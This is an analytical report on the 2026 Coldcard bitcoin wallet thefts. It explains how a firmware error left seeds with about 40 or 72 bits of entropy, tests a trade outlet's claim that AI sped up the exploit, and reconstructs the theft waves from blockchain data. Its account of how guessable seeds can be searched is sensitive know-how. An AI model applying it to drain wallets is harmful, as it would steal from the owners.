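# The Coldcard wallet thefts of 2026 and the part AI played in them

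## The thefts and the claim that AI hastened them

Thieves took about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses in the last days of July and the first days of August 2026. Grigera Naón reported these figures in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (2026), using counts by Galaxy Research, the research arm of the digital-asset company Galaxy. The victims had created their secret keys on the Coldcard, a small device that the Canadian firm Coinkite sells for keeping such keys offline. A 2021 error in the Coldcard's software had made the keys guessable. The thieves worked them out on their own computers without needing the devices, so keeping a device offline gave no protection. In early August, investigators had not linked the thefts to anyone in particular.

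People linked the thefts to AI almost immediately. Coinkite said it had to assume that someone had used AI to find the error. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and financial technology, went further and presented the thefts as a sign that AI is shortening the time before software flaws cause harm. Judging that claim requires some understanding of how someone can empty a wallet without touching it.

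### Keys, seeds and guesses

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank behind it. A public ledger, the blockchain, shows how much money each address holds, and anyone who has the address's key, a secret number, can move that money. Nobody checks the spender's identity or can reverse the payment. Owners therefore have to keep their keys secret, and the usual worry is that malicious software on a phone or laptop will copy them. A hardware wallet is a small device that makes the keys, stores them and signs payments internally, so the keys are never on a machine connected to the internet.

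The wallet makes one secret random number, the seed, and calculates every key from it by fixed, published rules, so even an owner with many addresses only has to look after the seed. Owners usually write it down as 12 or 24 ordinary words. If the device breaks, they can enter the words into another one and get the same keys.

This is convenient, but it also means that anyone with the seed controls the wallet. The device only holds a copy of the seed, behind a PIN. A stranger who gets the same number another way has the same keys, and neither the PIN nor the device's lack of an internet connection protects against this.

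The owner's safety depends on nobody else arriving at the seed, and entropy measures how unlikely that is. Entropy is counted in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely seeds, so *n* bits mean 2ⁿ possible seeds. One toss of a fair coin supplies one bit. One roll of a fair die supplies log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so 50 rolls supply about 129. Coinkite used this arithmetic in its *Coldcard Security Advisory* (2026), which told customers that 50 private dice rolls, added when they made the seed, supply at least 128 bits without any help from the device, although the Coldcard should have supplied 128 bits by itself.

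A number's entropy depends on how it was generated and cannot be judged from the number itself. A hardware random-number generator is a circuit that draws unpredictable numbers from physical noise. A software random-number generator is a program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value, and anyone who can work out that value can compute the same numbers. Both kinds of output look equally random, as do the seed words made from them. From 2021, the Coldcard mistakenly used a software generator to create its seeds. In its *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), Coinkite estimated that about 40 bits of entropy remained on the older models and about 72 on the newer ones.

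Those figures sound closer to 128 than they are. Suppose a thief can try a million seeds a second, a round figure for the sake of the arithmetic:

| Entropy | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 72 bits | about 4.7 × 10²¹ | about 150 million years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

More machines shorten the search in proportion. At six times the speed, the 40-bit search takes about two days, which fits the description by Bitquery, a blockchain-data company, of "a weekend of computing". The 72-bit search is far harder, though a large enough pool of machines would shorten it too, and Coinkite called the weakness of the newer models less severe "but still serious". No number of machines would meaningfully shorten the search in the last row.

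Anyone can check a guessed seed by calculating its addresses and looking up on the public ledger whether they hold money. No login page locks the guesser out after too many failures, and the owner gets no warning. The thief doesn't have to choose a victim beforehand, since one search through the weak seeds can turn up many people's wallets. A guessable seed is therefore much worse than a guessable PIN, which is useful only to someone who has the device.

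### Coinkite and its customers

Five Coldcard models made weak seeds: the older Mk2 and Mk3, and the newer Mk4, Mk5 and Q. Seeds from the Mk2 and Mk3 were by far the weakest. The newer models also mix in some output from secure elements, separate chips for guarding secrets, and Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter for bitcoin developers, gave this as the reason their seeds are harder to attack. The Stephan Livera Podcast's *Coldcard Mk5, quantum, and AI with NVK* (2026) introduced the Mk5 as a new device in May, less than three months before the thefts. Coinkite's other bitcoin products (Tapsigner, Opendime and Satscard) run on different code and do not have the flaw.

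Roberts (2026), in *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*, put Coldcard's share of the hardware wallet market at under 2%, well behind Ledger and Trezor. Roberts described the victims as long-standing bitcoin owners who understood the technology and had followed the standard advice to take their coins off exchanges and keep the keys offline on specialised hardware. Most large crypto thefts hit exchanges or people who took obvious risks, whereas these victims had spent extra money and effort to protect their coins.

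Coinkite has always published the Coldcard's source code. This is presumably part of the appeal for wary buyers, because outsiders can check the company's work. It also let anyone with patience, or with a good AI model, search five years of old firmware (the software built into a device) for mistakes. Everything that Coinkite and PYMNTS have said about AI is based on the code being public.

### What PYMNTS reported and what it inferred

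PYMNTS's *AI Collapses Exploit Window in Crypto Wallet Hack* (3 August 2026) contains the fullest version of the claim that AI hastened the thefts. It combines reporting on the thefts with an argument about the future of software security, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

The firmest claim PYMNTS makes is that the thieves did not have to break bitcoin's cryptography or get into an offline device from afar. The technical accounts agree with this reporting. Coinkite traced the fault to the way its programmers had combined sound components, and Bitcoin Optech described a bug that left seeds with too little entropy. Roberts, who was harsh about Coinkite's negligence, saw no failure in bitcoin itself.

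The claim behind the headline has weaker support. PYMNTS wrote that attackers "appear to have identified and exploited a software defect using artificial intelligence", and the headline drops the word "appear". The article's only support is Coinkite's assumption, which PYMNTS correctly reports as an assumption a few paragraphs later. PYMNTS cites no investigator and no trace of an AI tool. It also overstates what Coinkite wrote. Coinkite assumed that someone had used "AI" to review old firmware and stumbled on the problem. PYMNTS changes this to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models available at the time, and extends AI's role from finding the defect to exploiting it as well.

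PYMNTS then argues that old code is newly dangerous because AI makes it easier to search for flaws. By its account, finding an obscure fault somewhere between a cryptographic library, a device's firmware and its random-number generator used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so many flaws were safe in practice because most attackers lacked the means to find them. With an AI coding agent, the argument goes, an attacker can now go through public code, follow how its parts depend on one another, compare what the code should do with what it does, and repeat this over thousands of projects. That makes it worthwhile to look for flaws that used to take too much work to find.

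This is a sensible argument, and PYMNTS adds that it doesn't mean models can break every cryptographic system. But the article doesn't measure how much easier AI has made it to find bugs. Its figures come from a survey in which 71% of executives at large companies blamed organisational readiness for holding back AI's performance, and its one outside expert, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, was talking in February about moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Neither concerns how people find bugs. And even if AI has made such searches much easier in general, it doesn't follow that this thief used it. The Coldcard code was open to human readers for the whole five years, and a patient one could have found the same mistake.

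After discussing falling costs, PYMNTS makes its largest claim, that AI "is collapsing the window between vulnerability creation, discovery and exploitation". This is an odd description of the Coldcard case, in which the thefts came in July 2026, more than five years after the error entered the firmware in March 2021. PYMNTS presumably means that AI ended that period and that the next such flaw will not last as long. A single case cannot confirm that prediction.

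The article argues that one-off security reviews no longer suffice and that financial firms should keep re-examining code that passed an audit years ago, including borrowed open-source components and their build settings. This may well be good advice whatever part AI played in the thefts, since the Coldcard flaw survived five years of reviews. But more frequent reviews might not have caught it if they had concentrated on the same parts of the code. According to Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation*, the fault lay at a boundary between two borrowed components, while most reviewers look at the cryptographic and bitcoin-specific code.

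Two errors in the PYMNTS article affect how far it can be relied on. It said that nearly $89 million disappeared on Thursday 30 July. A PYMNTS story published the day before the article, *Coldcard Wallet Attack Losses Approach $89 Million* (2026), gave that sum as the total for three separate waves of theft identified by Galaxy Research, which took 1,367 bitcoin from 4,585 addresses. Reducing several days of theft to one matters because the article is about speed. The article also said that some of the victims had learned to memorise passphrases and add randomness with dice, and "then they lost everything". Coinkite's advisory contradicts this for anyone who took these precautions thoroughly. Coinkite does not consider a seed with 50 or more private dice rolls at risk from this flaw alone, and a thief who guesses a seed still has to discover any strong passphrase the owner added to it.

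### Three intervals inside the exploit window

An exploit window is the time between stages in a flaw's life, and its length depends on which stages are chosen. The PYMNTS phrase covers a flaw's creation, discovery and exploitation, but not its repair. The window is easier to analyze as three intervals: creation to discovery, discovery to first theft, and disclosure to repair. Any of them can shorten while the others stay the same, so each piece of evidence about the Coldcard thefts has to be considered in relation to all three.

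The interval from creation to discovery began in March 2021, when Coinkite released the first firmware with the error, and ended when somebody first understood what the error meant. Easier code-reading should shorten this interval. Whether that does harm depends on who finds the flaw first, and PYMNTS writes as though the attacker always does. If Coinkite or a friendly researcher had found the flaw in 2022, the short interval would have saved the victims' money, and "collapse" would be a strange word for it.

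The interval between discovery of the flaw and the first theft covers the thief's preparations. To get from knowing about a weak generator to having a list of wallets to empty, someone has to write the search program, find the computing power and run it. AI might speed up the programming but help little with the rest. A thief might also wait for more people to buy the device or for the price of bitcoin to rise. Bitcoin Optech dated the first thefts it knew of to 29 July 2026, which gives a rough end to the interval, but no public source establishes when it began.

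The missing date of discovery matters because it separates the time taken to find the flaw from the time taken to exploit it. A thief could have found the flaw in 2022 by reading the code without AI, then waited four years, or found it with a frontier model in mid-July 2026 and struck two weeks later. Either scenario would fit an error dating from March 2021 and thefts at the end of July 2026, but only the second would fit what PYMNTS says about AI.

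The interval from disclosure to repair is much better documented because it took place in public. It began with Coinkite's first security advisory, which The Block's *Bitcoin losses linked to Coldcard vulnerability grow to $70 million* (2026) dates to Thursday 30 July. The thefts had already begun. Owners noticed that their money was gone, and the search for an explanation led to the bug. The thieves therefore had a head start of roughly a day, which falls outside the intervals on either side of it. By 1 August Coinkite had corrected firmware ready for every affected model, but this ended the interval only for new seeds. An update cannot add entropy to an existing seed, so each owner of a weak one had to make a new seed and move the money to it, a step called migration. For those owners, the interval lasted until they migrated.

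AI could have helped thieves in this last period even if it played no part in finding the flaw. Bitcoin Optech reported that several developers reproduced the attack with the help of frontier models immediately after Coinkite described the problem, and it told readers to assume that thieves were actively exploiting the flaw. A thief who started late could presumably have used the same tools to reproduce the attack while owners were still moving their funds. But the developers, unlike whoever first found the flaw, already knew that it existed and roughly where it was.

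## What the code shows: sound cryptography, weak seeds

The fault that those developers reproduced began with Coinkite's sensible decision in 2021 to stop using its own code for elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin signatures depend on this kind of mathematics, which programmers can easily get subtly wrong. Coinkite switched to libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin Core, the most widely used bitcoin software, uses for the same job. After the thefts, Coinkite wrote that the "cryptographic choice was sound" but the integration was not.

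In Trezor's *Lessons from the Coldcard incident*, Andrew Kozlik, head of research and development at the rival maker, gives a commercial reason for the switch. Coldcard's early firmware contained cryptographic code written for Trezor under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who builds on the code to publish the result on the same terms. After another company built a product on Coldcard's published code, Coinkite decided to adopt a more restrictive licence, which meant rewriting everything derived from the GPL code, including the cryptographic core. Both reasons may be true, but Trezor has an interest in this version because it makes leaving the shared code look like Coinkite's original mistake.

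### How the wrong generator came to make the seeds

A library like libsecp256k1 does the arithmetic on keys, but the random number must come from elsewhere. Coldcard's firmware runs on MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language for small devices. To use libsecp256k1 from MicroPython, Coinkite added a connecting library called libNgU, which also had a function for producing random bytes. Before the March 2021 rewrite, the firmware generated seeds by directly calling Coinkite's own driver, the code that operates the hardware generator. In the rewrite, Coinkite's programmers switched seed generation to libNgU's function.

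The libNgU function gets its random numbers by calling a routine named rng_get. MicroPython has two versions of rng_get. One reads the chip's hardware generator, and the other computes numbers with a simple formula called Yasmarang. A setting decides which version goes into the firmware. Coinkite's driver had a different name, according to *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by the payments company Block and anonymous researchers. The libNgU function therefore could not call it.

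Coinkite had switched the MicroPython setting off in 2018, which replaced the hardware version of rng_get with the software version. Coinkite's programmer already had a driver, wanted neither version, and assumed that "off" would exclude both. The mistake did no harm for almost three years, because nothing important called rng_get until seed generation began to do so.

The libNgU code had a safeguard against this mistake, an instruction to stop building the firmware if the hardware generator was missing. But it tested only whether the setting existed, so it passed even though the setting was "off". The linker, the tool that joins the parts of a program, then matched the call to the only rng_get available, and the build finished without an error.

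From that point the software generator made the seeds, starting from predictable facts about the device instead of physical noise. The hardware generator still worked, but the firmware used it "just by chance, and only for less important things", as the programmer put it in Coinkite's technical account.

Coinkite says that nobody designed a weak fallback for the hardware generator, and that the hardware never failed in a way that would have triggered one. The code fits this account, since someone who wanted guessable seeds would have had little reason to write a safeguard requiring a hardware generator. Source code can't completely rule out malice, but Block and Trezor also describe an integration mistake.

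The mistake was avoidable. Trezor's firmware also runs on MicroPython and has its own driver for the hardware generator, but its programmers removed the software version of rng_get from the build, so a misdirected call could not have reached it.

The weak seeds date from 2021, though some accounts gave the flaw's age as eight years, which is the age of the Yasmarang formula in MicroPython. ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026) noted that Block put the start at version 4.0.0 of the firmware and Coinkite at 4.0.1. Coinkite's *Security Disclosure History* (2026) explains the difference. Block traced the source code, where the error first appears in 4.0.0, but Coinkite says it never released that version to the public. Coinkite's blog, however, announced 4.0.0 as released on 17 March 2021. CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) reports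 that the company's postmortem dates the faulty firmware's release to 29 March. On either date, the flaw was in customers' devices for more than five years.

### How many seeds were left

If Coinkite's estimate of about 40 bits is right, the error left the Mk2 and Mk3 with about 1.1 trillion possible seeds instead of the intended 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The firmware also put the generator's output through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number. This hid the weakness without reducing it. The same input always gives the same result, so a trillion possible inputs can produce at most a trillion seeds.

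Coinkite's higher estimate of about 72 bits for the newer models comes from a precaution it added in 2022. Each time an Mk4 starts, it feeds output from its two secure elements into the software generator. The programmer called this "a backup to a backup". Done properly, it would have largely made up for the 2021 error. But Block found that the firmware collects 40 bytes from the secure elements, condenses them and keeps only four, which is 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. Adding those 32 bits to the roughly 40 bits of the older models gives 72.

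Block published its own figures on the day the flaw became public:

| Models | Coinkite's estimate | Block's upper limit | Part from a sound random source, according to Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk2, Mk3 | about 40 bits | about 41 bits | none |
| Mk4, Mk5, Q | about 72 bits | about 73 bits | at most 32 bits |

Coinkite's estimates are close to Block's upper limits. Coinkite presents its numbers as the search a thief would face under its current assumptions, whereas Block calculated the largest search that could remain if the thief knew nothing about the device's condition when it made the seed and each unknown detail were independent of the others. Block considers neither assumption realistic, so the true figure may be much lower.

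The disagreement is about what should count as entropy. Most of the 72 bits on the newer models, and all of the 40 on the older ones, come from facts about the device. Unlike the result of a coin toss, which nobody can predict, these facts stop protecting the owner once somebody learns them. Block warned against reading its upper limit for the newer models as 73 bits of cryptographic security. Trezor described the worst case for the older models as "fully deterministic", meaning that someone who knew every relevant fact could compute the seed without guessing. The 150 million years that a 72-bit search would take at a million guesses a second is therefore the most optimistic figure for owners of newer models, and they shouldn't rely on it.

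Neither company had tested its figures thoroughly when it published them. Block published early because thefts were under way, and said it had not done full empirical testing to confirm that the flaw was exploitable. It made no claim about how long a complete search would take. Coinkite called its estimates preliminary and repeated them in its postmortem almost four months later. CoinLab reports that nobody has independently established the 72-bit figure.

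The evidence is better for the older models, because several developers reproduced the attack within days, as Bitcoin Optech reported. It isn't clear whether thieves succeeded against the newer ones. Coinkite's *Current Security Status* says the public record has no complete list of victims by model, so it cannot show that every Mk4, Mk5 and Q wallet escaped.

The code also cannot prove that thieves used this flaw in any particular theft. ThaiCERT wrote on 3 August that no public report clearly showed anyone rebuilding a victim's seed and matching it to the emptied addresses. Coinkite nevertheless states as fact that the attackers regenerated the keys. This is an inference from the code and the pattern of losses, but it is very probably right, since the error makes this kind of theft possible and the reports of missing money came from Coldcard users.

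The faulty function supplied other secrets besides seeds. According to Block, these include the keys for paper wallets (standalone keys printed by the owner), some of the temporary keys that protect data moving between devices, and passwords that the Coldcard generates. One option joins two generated results to make a longer password, but this doesn't double the entropy, because both results come from the same weak generator. A multisig wallet, which needs signatures from more than one key, was still weak if all its keys came from affected Coldcards.

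### Why dice protected a seed

Some owners had a source of randomness that the error couldn't affect, because the Coldcard let them roll an ordinary die while making a seed and type in the results. The firmware then hashed the device's own number together with the whole sequence of rolls to produce the final seed, so anyone trying to guess it needed both.

Even a thief who knew the device's part exactly would still not know the rolls. Fifty rolls of a fair die have 6⁵⁰ possible outcomes, or about 8.1 × 10³⁸. That is about 129 bits, and more than twice the number of possible 128-bit seeds. Since 49 rolls give just under 127 bits, 50 is the smallest number that reaches 128 from the dice alone. Rolling 99 times gives about 256 bits, the full strength of a 24-word seed.

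With at least 50 dice rolls, the device's contribution no longer matters. Fewer rolls still help, but ten add only about 26 bits, so the owner still depends partly on the faulty generator. Coinkite advises anyone who rolled fewer than 50 times, or can't remember how many times they rolled, to move the money to a new seed. The rolls must also be fair, independent and private, so an owner who photographed the results may have lost the protection.

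In August 2026 an outside researcher reported that the firmware on newer models could also miscount dice rolls, treating one key held down as several rolls. An owner who held a key down may therefore have entered fewer real rolls than the device counted. Coinkite fixed the bug the same month.

The PYMNTS remark about dice users losing everything may still be true of some of them, such as people who rolled a die only ten or fifteen times. According to Trezor, when users entered too few rolls, the Coldcard warned them but still made the seed, and people had lost money through weak dice seeds years before this episode. An owner who entered 50 fair and private rolls and still lost money would have lost it some other way, perhaps by exposing the seed words.

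Kozlik argues against concluding that dice are better than electronic generators, and the code supports him. The Coldcard's hardware generator could have made a sound seed on its own if the firmware had used it. Dice helped because the rolls came from outside the device and went into the seed by a route that the error didn't affect.

### Why reviewers missed the error

On 24 November 2026, Coinkite published an 18-page postmortem dated 23 November. CoinLab reports that, according to the postmortem, at least 15 independent reviews missed the flaw between 2021 and 2026, including one that used an AI security tool.

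Coinkite's explanation is that reviewers confirmed, correctly, that the hardware driver was in the finished firmware and looked right. But none of them traced a request for a new seed from beginning to end to see which generator it used.

To find the error, a reviewer had to read the Coldcard firmware, libNgU and MicroPython. Each looks reasonable on its own. The Coldcard settings turn off MicroPython's hardware routine, and a comment explains that Coinkite has its own. libNgU has a check that appears to require hardware. MicroPython supplies a software generator when a manufacturer turns off the hardware one, which is harmless in a device that doesn't make secret keys. The error appears only when someone reads all three together and notices that "off" satisfies libNgU's check.

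Coinkite's list of past security findings suggests that the reviewers were capable but looked elsewhere, in the usual places for hardware-wallet flaws: the chips, the PIN, the screen and the signing code. Some of this work was harder than reading a build setting. Ledger Donjon, the research lab of rival maker Ledger, spent years firing lasers at the Coldcard's chips, and in 2023 it recovered one of three test seeds from complete Mk3 devices. Other researchers found ways to trick an owner into approving a bad transaction or a multisig wallet containing an attacker's key. In 2025 Nathan Landon of the security firm Karma-X showed that a flaw in one optional feature let an attacker recover a private key from two signatures.

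In early 2022, before the Mk4 went on sale, Coinkite paid a researcher who goes by Lazy Ninja for a private review that included random-number generation. The review led Coinkite to add the secure-element precaution that kept only four bytes. Both came within a year of the error, but apparently neither Lazy Ninja nor Coinkite noticed which generator they were strengthening. Kozlik argues that simply tracing the generator's output back to its source would have exposed the software formula.

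Kozlik also criticises how Coinkite handled its own code changes. The programmer who wrote the faulty check added it directly to libNgU with a one-character description and no pull request, the usual step in which others review a change before it is added. The 2022 precaution was part of a pull request of more than a quarter of a million lines, which its author merged without any publicly visible review. This criticism is damaging, but Kozlik works for a competitor, and the public record would not show whether colleagues had checked the work in private. Still, Coinkite's own account describes no review that followed the path from seed generation to the hardware.

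Coinkite did find another serious mistake in the same batch of code. Version 4.0.0, which the company says it never released, left a debugging connection switched on that could have exposed a device's secrets to a connected computer after the owner logged in. Coinkite corrected this in version 4.0.1, which went out to customers with the seed error.

Version 4.0.0 also introduced reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the published source code and check that the result matches the firmware Coinkite distributes. This is a good defence against a company or an intruder secretly adding code to the firmware. It could not expose this error, because the published source contained it too and the two builds would have matched.

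Testing the seeds would not have helped either. Trezor notes that they passed the ordinary statistical tests for randomness. The libNgU code had a health check that rejected any number that came up twice in a row, but a software generator rarely produces such a repeat. Two customers with the same seed would have exposed the flaw, but comparing every customer's seed would probably have found no match. The postmortem's figures imply roughly 120,000 users. If each had made one seed and all 1.1 trillion possible seeds were equally likely, the chance that any two matched would be about 1%.

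A more direct test would have found the flaw. After the thefts, an independent tester watched an Mk4 with corrected firmware make a seed and counted eight four-byte readings from the hardware generator, which account for all 32 bytes the seed function requests. The same test on the old firmware should count none. In *How to evaluate a Bitcoin hardware wallet after a security incident*, Coinkite now similarly advises buyers to ask whether the firmware on sale reaches the source of randomness its documentation describes, and which version and parts of the firmware an audit covered.

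Block and other researchers each found the cause on 30 July, the same day they noticed reports of missing money. Those reports gave them good reason to examine how the Coldcard made its seeds. Earlier reviewers had no such clue, and few people would do the slow work of tracing a call through three bodies of code without a reason. The five years of missed reviews are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem for the PYMNTS argument that finding such a flaw used to take rare expertise and a lot of time. A thief who found the flaw before July 2026 would also have had to suspect the seeds without those reports.

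## What the blockchain shows: when the thefts happened and how many thieves there were

The thieves' transactions are on the blockchain, where anyone can see when the money moved, how much moved and which addresses received it. Most of what the public knows about the thieves comes from Galaxy Research, where Alex Thorn, the head of firmwide research, followed the stolen coins. Galaxy couldn't see who owned an address or which device had made its key, so it had to recognise the thefts by the pattern of the transactions and then look for victims who could confirm them.

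### How Galaxy grouped the thefts

The coins at a bitcoin address rarely match the price of a purchase exactly, so the wallet sends the remainder back to the spender as change. A thief emptying an address has no reason to leave change. Senders also choose a fee rate, quoted in satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per unit of transaction size, which normally varies from one sender to the next. If hundreds of transactions within an hour pay the same rate and leave no change, they probably come from one program.

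Engineers at Block noticed a run of thefts with a shared pattern, and Galaxy used their description to map the rest of the run, The Block reported on 31 July. Galaxy calls such a group a wave. *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* (WuBlockchain, 2026) reports that the core transactions in this first wave paid a fee of exactly 30 satoshis per unit of transaction size, and that most of the money soon ended up in four addresses. The second wave mostly paid 10 or 50 satoshis per unit, so a search for the first wave's fee alone would have missed it.

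A shared pattern suggests a single sender, but it doesn't show that the sender was a thief. Galaxy acknowledged that a theft "looks the same as if a coin owner chose to move coins". In either case, the transaction is valid and signed with the right key.

If a Coldcard user reports a loss from an address in one of the waves, thieves probably emptied the other addresses in that wave too. More than 200 victims had contacted Thorn by early August, according to Galaxy Research (2026), and an AI agent was sorting their messages. These reports support each wave as a whole, but Galaxy has not verified that every address in a wave came from a weak Coldcard seed.

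The method can also miss thefts. If a thief empties a single wallet at an ordinary fee, there are no related transactions to group, and Galaxy would learn of the theft only if the owner noticed and contacted it. *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026), an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, warned that victims often come forward over months or years.

After disclosure, innocent transactions were more likely to be mistaken for thefts, because worried owners, like the thieves, were emptying old addresses into new ones. The analytics company CryptoQuant counted about 645,000 active bitcoin addresses on 30 July and nearly a million the next day, but it couldn't tell how many belonged to Coldcard owners.

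The suspected fourth wave falls into this period. On 3 August Thorn found 218 transactions, in 15 blocks (about two and a half hours), that emptied 462 addresses. All the coins had reached those addresses after the flawed firmware came out, and such sweeps were about 45 times as frequent as in a comparison period before the thefts. Both facts are also consistent with Coldcard owners moving their own money. Their coins would also mostly date from after March 2021, and they had no reason to hurry in the comparison period. Most of the transactions also sent coins to a new address for each emptied one, as an owner might.

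Thorn later removed some false positives, including 89 multisig addresses, and added newly confirmed transactions, which brought the estimate to 448.7 bitcoin from 709 addresses. That is an average of 0.63 bitcoin per address, compared with 0.08 in the second and third waves. A new thief may have reached seeds that the others had not, or many of the supposed victims may have been owners moving their own bitcoin to safety. The Block's *Bitcoin losses from Coldcard hack could swell to $130 million* (2026) reported that Galaxy had "medium-high confidence" that one attacker was behind most of the wave, but that no victim had yet confirmed being part of it. Galaxy therefore listed the wave separately.

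The figures for the first wave are much firmer, because a second company reached nearly the same result by another route. For Bitquery's *The Coldcard wallet hack* (2026), analysts looked for the addresses that had collected the money. An address counted as a thief's only if it met four conditions:

- It received its first payment on or after 29 July.
- Many separate addresses paid into it.
- Those payments left exactly nothing behind.
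- It paid out to no more than two destinations.

The last condition kept out businesses such as exchanges, including two addresses that had handled more than 51,000 bitcoin between them.

Bitquery found 1,199 emptied addresses and 1,050 stolen bitcoin in the first wave, without using anyone's published figures. Galaxy had found about 1,195 addresses and 1,083 bitcoin, a 3% difference in the amount stolen. Bitquery's conditions work less well for the later thefts, because a theft would not meet the second condition if the thief sent each victim's coins to a separate new address. This may partly explain why Bitquery could trace only about 78% of the total that Galaxy had confirmed by then.

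### Forty-one minutes on 29 or 30 July

The first wave ran from 01:10 to 01:51 UTC on 30 July. In those 41 minutes the thief or thieves took 1,082.65 bitcoin, then worth about $70.2 million, which was most of the total stolen. The average address lost 0.9 bitcoin, roughly eleven times as much as in the second and third waves.

Some sources date the thefts to 29 July and others date the same thefts to 30 July. At 01:10 UTC on 30 July, it was still 9:10 p.m. on Wednesday 29 July in Toronto and New York. Bitcoin Optech (2026) says the thefts happened on 29 July and the owners discovered them on 30 July. Coinkite's postmortem, as CoinLab reports it, also has the thefts starting on 29 July. Galaxy, Bitquery and TRM Labs use 30 July. Because the choice of date can make the thief's head start look a day longer or shorter than it was, any calculation of the exploit window has to use UTC times.

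The time of Coinkite's first advisory is less certain. WuBlockchain puts it about 30 hours after the first transfers, which would be shortly after 3 a.m. on Friday 31 July in Toronto. The Block dates it to Thursday, which ended in Toronto less than 27 hours after the first transfers. WuBlockchain may have rounded its figure, or the two outlets may have used different time zones. Either way, the first wave of thefts ended well before the advisory.

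The first people to notice the transfers on 30 July saw only about half of them, and nothing in the transactions identified Coldcard. The bitcoin security researcher Jameson Lopp pointed out that some owners appeared to have lost only some of their coins, which raised the possibility that the thief had individual keys rather than seeds. That was a reasonable guess from the blockchain alone, but an explanation based on the firmware later replaced it.

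### Why the total kept changing

Galaxy's count rose as it found more thefts, but the totals in circulation also cover different things:

| Date of count (2026) | Bitcoin | Addresses | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 594 | about 500 | an early, partial view of the first wave |
| 31 July | 1,082.65 | 1,196, later 1,195 | the first wave |
| 1 August | 1,367.05 | 4,585 | the first three waves |
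| 3 August | about 1,816 | 5,294 | three waves and the unconfirmed fourth |
| 3 August | 1,596 | about 7,300 | three waves and 14 smaller incidents |
| mid-August | 1,778.84 | more than 8,600 | Galaxy's updated count |
| 7 September | 1,806 | not stated | Galaxy's updated count and a newly found group of 58 addresses |

The 594 bitcoin are only part of the first wave, and adding them to the later totals would be a mistake. TRM Labs described them as the whole first wave, followed by three more, which makes the first wave look about half its real size.

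Grigera Naón (2026) reported the total of 1,816 bitcoin on 3 August, and TRM Labs repeated it. This total adds the 448.7 bitcoin of the suspected fourth wave to the 1,367.05 of the first three, on the assumption that no address appears in both, and leaves out the smaller incidents. Galaxy's other total from the same day includes those incidents but leaves out the fourth wave. Adding all four waves and the smaller incidents gave 2,055 bitcoin, or about $130 million, which is evidently the source of the figure of nearly $130 million in Galaxy's newsletter.

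Galaxy's 3 August total of 1,816 and its mid-August total of 1,779 are close mainly by coincidence. The later total covers over 3,000 more addresses and apparently still excludes the fourth wave, which Galaxy had not confirmed by September. The drop is therefore not a small correction to a nearly complete count, since Galaxy went on finding thefts for weeks after 3 August.

Galaxy found the last group of addresses by watching a thief spend coins. The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026) reported that the thief spent coins Galaxy was already tracking together with coins from 58 addresses it had not known about. This requires the keys to both sets, so the same person probably held them all. Adding these addresses brought the total to 1,806 BTC, the highest figure that excludes the fourth wave. CoinLab was still quoting 1,778.84 BTC in late November,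 so later articles don't necessarily use the updated total.

The dollar values of the thefts differ mostly because the price of bitcoin changed. The mid-August total was worth about $115 million at the price on the day of the first wave, just under $65,000. The Block valued the September total at $143.9 million, using that day's price of nearly $80,000. The number of stolen coins had risen by 1.5% and the price by about 23%, so the count in bitcoin is the better measure of how the thefts grew.

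PYMNTS and Bitquery both made the theft look faster than it was. PYMNTS assigned $89 million in losses to 30 July, but the first wave accounts for only $70.2 million of that. Bitquery wrote in its headline that $80 million disappeared in 41 minutes, but according to the article, about $68 million disappeared in that time and the rest in later waves.

Nobody knows how many people lost money. The Block reported that Galaxy had identified 190 victims by mid-August, presumably counting only those it could name or had heard from. Coinkite had linked loss reports to 242 customer accounts by 18 November and said the true number was probably higher. The number of emptied addresses doesn't show the number of victims, because one owner may have hundreds of addresses. Bitquery explains this in its notes on method, but in its article it counts 795 addresses emptied by a single transaction as 795 people.

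### At least 15 thieves

Galaxy first suspected a handful of coordinated operators. In its August newsletter, it raised the estimate to at least 15 attackers, each using the flaw independently. Bitquery credits this figure to Coinkite, but it appears in Galaxy's newsletter, without a breakdown. Galaxy may have counted a different thief for each of the 14 smaller incidents and one more for all the big waves, which would explain the words "at least".

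The evidence for how many thieves there were comes from how the transactions were built. Galaxy was fairly confident that a single operator controlled each wave. It found that the first two waves were alike in how the money was gathered, what kinds of address it was sent to and which of a wallet's possible series of addresses were emptied, which made a shared operator plausible, though not certain. In the third wave, the money was gathered and the transactions were grouped differently, so either the first thief had changed tools or a different thief was responsible. TRM Labs also saw signs of several attackers, which was one of its reasons for not naming a suspect.

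Similar transactions are weaker evidence of a single thief than Galaxy's early statements suggested. On 31 July, Galaxy said the pattern of the first wave showed "these were all the same attacker". Bitquery points out that nobody can tell from the blockchain alone whether one person or several people ran the same software. It found three main collecting addresses in the first wave, all active at the same time, with no payments between them. Either a single program or three partners could have produced this pattern. One thief using several programs could also look like several thieves. The figure of 15 is therefore best read as a count of distinct methods, and the number of thieves could be higher or lower.

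The transactions make it unlikely that the thief was somebody who knew a particular victim, such as a relative or a business partner. Some victims found a tiny payment in their records from around the time of the theft and took it for a test by such a person. Bitquery traced one of these payments, of 294 satoshis, or about 19 cents. It was one of 902 pieces of bitcoin that a single transaction collected from 795 addresses. Somebody with a grudge against one family would probably not have held the keys to hundreds of unrelated addresses.

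### Most of the coins have not moved

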